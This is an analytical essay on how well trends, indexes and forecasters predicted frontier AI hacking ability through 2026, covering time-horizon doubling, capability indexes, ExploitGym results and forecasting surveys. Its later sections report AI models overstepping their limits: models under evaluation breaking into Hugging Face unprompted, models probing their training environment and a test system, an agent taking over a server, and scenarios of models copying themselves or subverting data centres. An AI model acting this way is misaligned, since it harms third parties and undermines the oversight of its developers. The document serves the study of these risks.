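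Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of the discoverers of scaling laws for language models, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. His main objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. A report on his reply by the Chinese site IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

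| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

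Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pre-training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue the wrong goals. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic adds that companies could use the time below the limit to find better training methods. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors placed inside the companies.

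Pachocki's partial answer is that pre-training creates a model's abilities and later training only brings them out, so o3's abilities were already latent in a model with GPT-4o's loss. That may be true, but it doesn't help a forecaster much, because someone who knew GPT-4o's loss in 2024 would still have had to guess how much reinforcement learning could bring out, and how soon.

The problem is just as serious for exploits. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses on OpenAI's chart. GPT-5.5 wrote 120 of the exploits in ExploitGym, but nobody reported anything comparable from GPT-4.5 when it came out in early 2025. A limit on loss that allowed GPT-4.5 would probably have allowed GPT-5.5 too.

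## Extrapolating trends across successive models

Loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Plotting the results of finished models against their release dates and extending the line avoids this problem, because the results reflect every source of improvement. Outsiders can also use this method. But the method requires a measure that stays useful for several years, and most benchmarks saturate sooner. Researchers therefore track either the length of the tasks that models can complete or an index that combines many benchmarks.

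### From success rates to a doubling time

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, developed the task-length measure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time human experts need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's o3, it was about 110 minutes.

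To estimate it, researchers fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time an expert needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. To read off the 80% horizon, set the left side to 0.8 and solve for *t*:

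*t*₈₀ = *h* · 2^(−1.39/β)

If β is about 0.69, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours would then have an 80% horizon of one hour, and would succeed at a fifth of 16-hour tasks. This slope roughly fits METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, notes that models reach a given task length at 80% reliability about 14 months after they reach it at 50%, which is long enough for the horizon to double twice. The two horizons doubled every 213 and 212 days.

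To find a doubling time, researchers take the models that were the best available at release, plot log₂ of the horizon *h* against release date, and fit a straight line. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year and takes *d* × log₂(*T*/*h*) months to reach a target length *T*. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, or slightly more than threefold growth a year, and said the pace might have quickened since 2024.

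### AISI's trend for cyber tasks

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies this method to a suite of security tasks, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. AISI uses the 80% horizon. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

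Even the faster of these trends could have given a date about 17 months too late for eight-hour tasks. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, at 16 minutes, which is 4.9 doublings short of eight hours. If each doubling took 8 months, models would have reached eight hours in early 2029, and if each took 4.7 months, around September 2027. But both new models, announced in April 2026, were close to perfect on AISI's six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. This comparison is rough, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line and six tasks are a small sample.

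AISI cannot say how far above the trend the two models are. Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes, and these models hardly ever failed. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite provides no evidence about the task length at which their success rate would start to fall. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what recent models can do. Without this limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, and thinks more would improve results even there.

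The February estimate did not depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also agreed with METR's results for software tasks, which imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's suite also includes security puzzles. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR had only six samples between two and four hours when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most were capture-the-flag challenges. The model failed them all, which distorted the whole curve.

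METR's suite has also become too easy for the best models. Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, that range covers almost 16 months of progress, so nobody could tell from this one result whether the trend had changed.

Even the date of a data point can be unclear, because a model's score can rise substantially without a new release. The first snapshot of Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed the range that simulates industrial control systems. A later snapshot completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

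### Why doublings are not all equal

A doubling time depends on the slope of the success curve as well as on how fast models improve. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which uses workers' ratings of AI output on ordinary job tasks, notes that an almost flat curve would give an extremely short doubling time even if models had barely improved. If the log-odds of success on every task rise by *g* in a year, and fall by β each time task length doubles, the horizon doubles *g*/β times that year. When *g* is 1, a β of 0.69 gives a doubling time of 8.3 months, and a β of 0.35 gives 4.2 months. Two test suites could therefore produce very different doubling times from the same improvement in the odds.

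Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's tasks is in this flat range. If security tasks follow the same pattern, some of the early growth in AISI's horizons took little improvement in the models, and the later growth reflects more progress than the doubling time suggests.

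Forecasts for tasks longer than any in the suite depend on the shape of the curve. Ord first suggested that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Like a chain of equally hard steps, this gives a success rate of 2^(−*t*/*h*). On a task four times as long as the horizon, the model would succeed 6% of the time, compared with 20% on the logistic curve above. Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a single set of results on different tasks cannot settle this. If tasks differ in difficulty, the average failure rate will appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. Distinguishing these two explanations requires repeated runs on the same tasks.

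### Many benchmarks on one scale

The other approach avoids human task times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted item-response theory, which was designed for comparing people who have taken different exams. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 4, a model scores 88% when its ability is half a unit above the difficulty and 12% when it is half a unit below.

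A computer estimates *C* and *D* by searching for the values that best reproduce the known scores, which in this case were 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmarks in common can be compared if other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. When an old benchmark saturates, harder ones can measure the most capable models, so the trend can continue. The time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty, and the two measures mostly agree. A straight-line fit from ability to the logarithm of METR's time horizons explained 85% of the variation between models.

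Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. These models are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this training had been improving by 6 points a year.

Ho and colleagues also found that a straight line drawn in September 2024, just before this change, would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. They chose this date as the hardest case, so the small error is encouraging. But nothing in the earlier scores indicated that a new training method was about to arrive.

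Researchers can sometimes detect such a break soon afterwards. In simulations where progress suddenly doubled in speed, Ho and colleagues usually detected the change within two to three months. But their method reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. They recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

Even when a trend has clearly broken, the shape of the new one may be uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight types of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date, by fitting each to early results and checking it against later ones. Progress had clearly sped up on three of four measures. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted best, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well, and these diverge widely if extended for a few years. Those three measures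 mainly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Exploits are also easy to check, which may be one reason models have improved so fast at developing them.

### Would a general index have predicted the jump in exploits?

Mythos Preview is seven months ahead of the earlier trend on the Cyber-ECI, Epoch AI's index of security benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 is three months ahead. A model's lead in months is its distance above the trend line divided by the line's yearly rise, multiplied by 12.

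The Cyber-ECI would have given little warning in April. Epoch AI says much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from a few tests, including ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which came out only in May.

Scores on the general index stayed close to the trend at first. A rise of 14 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 would have put the best model at 161.7 in early June 2026. Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, scored 162.5, less than a month ahead of the trend.

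Still, a small rise in general ability can come with a large rise in the ability to develop exploits. The table compares Epoch AI's general scores with the ExploitGym results.

| Model | General index (90% interval) | ExploitGym exploits using the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 150.9 (149.3–152.0) | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 (152.5–157.1) | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | 15 |
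| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 (154.1–157.7) | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 (154.6–158.4) | 54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | 120 |

Both measures rank the models in the same order, except for Opus 4.7, which often gave up early. GPT-5.5 scores less than four points above Opus 4.6 on the general index, a gap equal to about three months of progress, but it wrote eight times as many exploits.

Suppose ExploitGym had existed in March 2026. A forecaster could have fitted the item-response formula to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, assuming that 65% of the flaws were exploitable. For a model with GPT-5.5's general score, the fitted curve predicts about 230 exploits, nearly twice GPT-5.5's actual total. Adding GLM-5.1, which came out in April, lowers the prediction to about 85. Both forecasts would have predicted a substantial rise from GPT-5.4's 54, but the first is almost three times the second.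 The exercise also makes the method look better than it should, because it uses index scores that Epoch AI calculated later, with more benchmarks.

Anthropic's own index provides more direct evidence on Mythos Preview. It uses the same formula with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. To test for acceleration, Anthropic fits one line to its best models up to a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divides the second slope by the first. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

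The larger ratio covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had released the same model two months later, the second slope would have been roughly half as steep. Mythos Preview's own score is also uncertain, because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it. Anthropic did not know whether the faster pace would continue. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research, the details of which it withheld, and concluded that AI assistance had not doubled its rate of progress.

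In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above a trend line for general ability that rises 13.6 points a year, or five months ahead of trend. Opus 4.7 was only one point above the line, within the margin of error. On Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview's lead in general ability was not much smaller than its seven-month lead in security. A forecaster who knew its general score could have expected a big improvement in exploits, but one who had only extended the general trend would have underestimated that score and so would not have predicted the jump in exploits.

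Epoch AI's figures for Fable 5 don't show a lead of that size. The two indexes use different benchmarks, and the interval around Fable 5's score covers nearly three months of progress in each direction. A break of a few months can easily appear on one index and not the other.

### A trend measured in stolen money

Anthropic's smart contract test has a far shorter doubling time than any of these. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money automatically. The model has to find a flaw in each contract and exploit it to steal funds in a simulation, and its score is the total value stolen. In the version Cheng and colleagues published in May 2026, all 12 contracts had been attacked in real life after the models' training data ended.

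The value stolen doubled every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months for later ones. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, compared with $20 million for the next best model. Anthropic had predicted in an earlier post that the growth would eventually level off, but it had not yet done so.

A doubling time of 0.7 months means growth of about 145,000 times in a year. At that rate, a model tested a year later would steal $5 trillion from the same 12 contracts, but they don't hold that much, and Mythos Preview had already exploited all of them. The total stolen also depends heavily on which contracts a model can exploit. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from one contract that no other model could exploit and another that only Opus 4.7 could also exploit. The trend is good evidence that models were getting better at such attacks, but a doubling time in dollars is a poor measure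 of how fast they were improving.

### A faster pace by late 2026

In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement behind this estimate was that scores on Anthropic's index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

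This estimate includes unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still have been explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. The estimated speed-up in Haiku 5.5's system card was about 1.7 times, before METR added the newer models. An outsider who relies on released models may therefore see a change of pace months after the developer does.

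METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with great uncertainty. It also warned that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged Anthropic's August public risk report to have understated the acceleration.

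The public index also rose above its trend that month. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, reported a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2, five points above the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. If the best score had risen 14 points a year since GPT-5, it would have been about 167.6, so Fable 5.2 was between five and six months ahead of the trend.

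### Using a trend without trusting its dates

These trends have predicted the direction of change correctly every time, and usually the pace to within a factor of about two. In late 2025, a security team could have used them to predict that models would soon handle much longer attacks, and AISI could have used them to see that it needed harder tests. When the trends were wrong, they mostly underestimated the pace. Later models improved faster than predicted by AISI's November estimate, its February estimate and the general index's trend of 14 points a year.

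A forecaster could respond by assuming a shorter doubling time, but it would be hard to say how much shorter. Part of Mythos Preview's lead was probably a one-off, since Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and was back on Anthropic's earlier trend line. Planning for a range is safer. A tenfold rise in the time horizon takes 3.3 doublings, which is 27 months at AISI's first estimate of 8 months per doubling and 16 months at its second estimate. If progress on cyber tasks has since doubled in speed, as METR estimates for Anthropic's models in general, the same rise would take about 8 months.

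Even this range applies to an average over many tasks. A specific capability, such as writing a working browser exploit without help, may depend on one hard step, and nobody knows beforehand which horizon or index score a model will need to complete that step. For example, GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, but on ExploitBench, with the benchmark's standard software, it never ran its own code in V8.

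## What experts, forecasters and developers predicted

People can consider information that a trend line of past scores leaves out, such as how developers train their models, which skills overlap, and what a company may already have in testing. Several groups used this kind of judgement to forecast AI hacking before April 2026, but none seems to have published a dated probability that a model would write working exploits for a major browser or operating system. Their forecasts were about puzzle scores, companies' risk ratings and a fictional AI company, so they are only indirect evidence of whether anyone anticipated Mythos Preview.

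### A survey of 421 forecasters

Around the beginning of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Most of the 421 respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI later compared the respondents' median forecasts with what happened.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
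|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Respondents' least accurate forecast was for Cybench, the one security benchmark. They expected about half the actual improvement, measured in log-odds. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations they gave and found two likely causes. Some respondents thought the puzzles looked hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

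Five benchmarks are too few to show whether people overlook abilities that developers aren't aiming for. That would explain why respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, which companies work hard to do well on, and underestimated it on Cybench. But respondents also underestimated progress on OSWorld, even though developers were openly trying to make models better at using computers.

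Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would rate the risks of its own models as low, medium, high or critical. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium during 2025, a 65% chance of the same rise for autonomy, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose.

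The Brier score, the usual measure for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The three median forecasts score 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is about the same as the 0.25 that someone would score by always answering 50%. Most of the error comes from biology, where many respondents doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help.

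The forecasting site Metaculus also hosted the cybersecurity question, which would resolve "yes" if OpenAI reported, by December 31, 2025, a model that scored medium or higher before any safeguards. Only eight people answered. Readers would have learned little about exploits even from a confident and correct "yes", because medium is two levels below the top of the scale.

### The AI 2027 scenario

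*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is a scenario about a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. In the part set in late 2025, training OpenBrain's model to write code and browse the web by itself also makes it "a good hacker". Anthropic gave a very similar explanation of Mythos Preview a year after the scenario was published. This is probably the best advance statement of the by-product view, but "a good hacker" could describe almost anything from a useful assistant to a model that takes over servers.

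*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicted that the leading company's best internal model would score 80% on Cybench in December 2025 and 100% in December 2026, with up to ten tries per puzzle and at no more than the cost of human experts. The best public score at the end of 2025 was 82%. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had solved all the Cybench puzzles that Anthropic gave it (35 of the 40), about eight months ahead of the forecast date for 100%.

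Dean had fitted a logistic curve to past scores, which many survey respondents had not done. He also wrote a few months after them and had newer results to work from. The newer results can't be the whole explanation, though, because members of his group who took the survey also did much better than the crowd on Cybench, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

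For abilities beyond Cybench, Dean defined a model's "hacking horizon" as how long a top team of five professionals would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. He predicted a horizon of 50 minutes for December 2025 and 5 hours for December 2026. Five hours for a team of five is 25 person-hours, or about three working days. By July 2026, AISI had found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network, a task it estimated would take human experts several working days. This suggests that models again reached Dean's December 2026 level months early, but the comparison is rough because his definition covers hacking tasks in general and a single simulated network is a much narrower test.

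The AI Futures Project reviewed its own predictions shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The group thought models were already very good at helping people hack, but was unsure how well they could hack on their own, an ability it had named a year earlier.

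In April 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch published *AI 2027 Update*, which matches the "good hacker" line to Mythos Preview. FutureSearch wasn't independent, because it had contributed its own, more cautious forecasts to AI 2027, and it concedes that a story is hard to score. Some of its matches are loose. For example, it compares OpenBrain's decision to keep a model secret within a small group with Anthropic's decision to announce Mythos Preview and share it with about 40 organisations.

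The timing is just as hard to judge. The scenario predicted a good hacker in late 2025, which was a few months too early if Mythos Preview is the model that fits that description. Dean's date was eight months too late if the test is the perfect Cybench score he predicted.

### Warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic

On December 10, 2025, OpenAI warned in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that its future models could reach "High" cyber capability. A model at this level can develop working zero-day exploits to attack well-defended systems remotely, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. OpenAI's models had raised their score on capture-the-flag puzzles from 27% in August to 76% in November. The company expected this improvement to continue and was planning as though each new model could reach the High level.

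OpenAI's statement mentioned exploit development four months before Anthropic's announcement and was much more precise than "good hacker", but it gave no probability or date. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), based on an advance copy, changed "could reach" to "likely". In the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI rated that model below High but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future".

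On February 5, 2026, eight weeks after the December warning, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, nonetheless wrote that the model "hits" High (Fortune, 2026). Stronger evidence came from GPT-5.5's exploits on ExploitGym in the spring and then from a real break-in in July. The prediction came true after either two months or seven, depending on how much evidence one requires.

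OpenAI didn't forecast how strong the ability would be, and its puzzle scores would not have helped much, because the test was nearly saturated just as the ability it was meant to track became dangerous. Another gain as large as the one between August and November, measured in log-odds, would have raised the score to about 96%.

OpenAI may also have known more than it published. GPT-5.3-Codex was eight weeks from release, so staff could have seen early results from it or from related models. The same may be true of Anthropic's warning of March 6, 2026, when its staff already had an early version of Mythos Preview. Developers seem to have been worse at predicting each other's progress, since GPT-5.5 arrived much sooner than Anthropic's Logan Graham had expected a rival to Mythos Preview.

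### The virology test

A forecast about AI in biology is easier to check, because the question was precise and the result was measured soon afterward. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It asked when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

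Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AI to outperform a group of top virologists only after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that in April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched such a group. Matching is slightly less than outperforming, but the difference hardly matters when most forecasts were off by at least five years.

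The mistake affected the experts' estimates of danger. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team by early 2026. Presumably many of them gave the lower figure partly because they thought AI was years from matching the team. Troubleshooting on paper is still much easier than making a virus, and the 1.5% is only a judgement. But anyone who used the 0.3% for planning was relying on AI not matching the top team, which it was about to do.

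Such a large error so soon after the forecasts suggests that many participants didn't know what existing models could do. Better information about those models would have helped them more than a better theory of AI progress.

The institute's more recent expert panel had much newer data, but progress still outpaced its forecasts. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked what length of task the best model would be able to complete with 80% success at the end of the year, on METR's measure. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's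 median forecast and close to the other two.

The same experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, which seems inconsistent with their other answer. Together, the two answers imply that the horizon would slightly more than double by December and then take about another four years to do so again. If it had kept doubling every four months, as METR's data suggested, it would have gone from 3.1 hours to 8 in about five and a half months.

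### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. The day after OpenAI disclosed its role, Epoch AI argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that nobody should have been surprised that the models could do this.

Epoch AI bases its case on expert assessments and five sets of tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges, CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber, a hard benchmark from the security company Irregular. Frontier models had already found flaws in real code, turned them into exploits and taken over realistic simulated networks. During the FrontierCyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had discovered new flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Epoch AI accepts that the exact details of the incident would have been hard to predict.

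The test results all predate the incident, so they could have informed a prediction. Anyone who had read the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, knew that it could find and exploit serious flaws. They needed to predict only that it could do the same outside a test, which was still uncertain because several of these tests had no defenders. It would have been much harder to predict in 2025 that such a model would exist by the following summer. Epoch AI's chart puts Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier trend in cyber capability, so someone who had extended that trend a year before would have expected weaker models.

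None of this explains why the models attacked a company without being told to. In a hacking benchmark, the tester tells the model to break in, so a high score shows what the model can do when asked. Epoch AI treats the models' choice to attack as a separate and very important matter, as does *AI 2027*. In the part set in January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that a model could hack into servers and copy itself, but the tests do not show whether it would try to.

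Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that the scenario predicted this behaviour too. It argued that companies would train models to succeed at long tasks, and that this would give the models goals based on success, which they might pursue in ways nobody intended. This fits what happened at OpenAI, where models trying to do well on a security test went much too far to get the answers. However, Alexander was writing about his own group's forecast after the event, and the forecast gave no probability that a model would attack another company in 2026.

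Some more specific evidence existed beforehand. AISI had described a model that was mistakenly given an impossible security task and tried to get into the testing system, which set off an alert. OpenAI's models had also been probing the limits of their training environment since May. OpenAI therefore had better grounds than any outsider to expect unrequested hacking, if its staff had been looking at the right records.

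### Why the record looks better than it is

After a striking event, people who expected something like it are more likely to speak up than those who didn't. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, titled its analysis of the Hugging Face incident *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Yet the institute also released a survey of 111 national security practitioners, who answered before the incident, and its announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, noted that many of them had recently had to revise their own predictions. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote of OpenAI's problems with an unreleased model that "everything is going as predicted", but he did not give the full list of predictions needed to check this.

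Public admissions of failure are rarer and more useful. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) says that an earlier article about the pace of AI development "completely failed to anticipate" the jump to Mythos Preview. The investor-written State of AI Report grades every forecast it makes, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. These grades let readers see the misses, but they are weak evidence of skill because the forecasts had no probabilities attached and a forecaster can get more hits by choosing safe predictions.

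Vague predictions are easier to count as correct. One prediction in Digital Watch's *Ten cybersecurity predictions for 2026 from experts* was that AI would speed up existing attack techniques and lower attackers' costs. This was correct, but it would also have been correct if models had improved only slightly.

Precisely worded forecasting questions can exclude closely related events. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. The rule is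 clear and the institute applied it correctly, but a reader who saw only "not yet resolved" would not know that a similar restriction had been imposed.

Forecasters sometimes define the event they are predicting inconsistently. Dean gave a 1% chance that the leading company's best model could achieve "partial subversion" of its own data centre in December 2026. In one place he defines this as running unmonitored work while the staff are either unaware or unable to regain control. In another, the staff must be unable to regain control without shutting the computers down. The OpenAI agent's takeover of a server in June 2026 might meet the first definition, but the case that it meets the second is much weaker.

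Developers have reasons both to exaggerate dangerous capabilities and to keep quiet about them. A warning that the next model may be very good at hacking also advertises the model, and OpenAI's December post promoted a security product, Aardvark, alongside the warning. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, it offered $10 million in credits to people who wanted to build defensive tools on its models. But a High rating requires the company to add safeguards and invites scrutiny, which is why some survey respondents expected companies to hide their Cybench scores. Readers can't remove either bias by guessing which is stronger. It helps more if the developer commits to a predicted score on a named test and an outside group runs the test.

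### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might eventually make these forecasts themselves. In mid-2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* reported that professionals hired by Metaculus still forecast much better than o3, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against 0.1352 (lower is better). The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the professionals' score is a median. A few bad misses raised their mean to 0.1573, so they did worse than o3 on average if o3's score is a mean.

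In March 2026, superforecasters also led on ForecastBench, which continually compares human and AI forecasters, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and only a fraction of the questions had resolved by then. Both results predate the strongest models of late 2026, so the superforecasters' lead may be smaller now.

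Nobody seems to have published a test of whether AI forecasters can predict the abilities of the next frontier model. Those that do well on general questions may do less well on this one, because major releases are infrequent and forecasters outside the company don't know what it changed in training. A fairly cheap test would be to have AI and professional forecasters give probability ranges, before each release, for the new model's scores on a fixed set of security tests. The organisers could then publish every forecast once the results were in.

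## How testing finds a capability, and how it misses one

None of the published forecasts gave a date for working browser exploits, so Anthropic had to discover the ability by testing the model. Testing is more dependable than forecasting, but it mostly finds what testers look for and often underestimates what a model can do.

### From a list of harms to a score

Evaluators start by choosing a harm to test for. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic assesses four risks under its main safety policy: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned models in sensitive positions, and AI that greatly speeds up research in fields such as weapons or AI itself. The company tests for cyberattacks separately.

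Next, testers build tasks and decide what score would be notable. For one long virology task, Anthropic set this threshold at 0.80. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and Mythos Preview scored 0.81, so a difference of 0.02 put them on opposite sides of the threshold.

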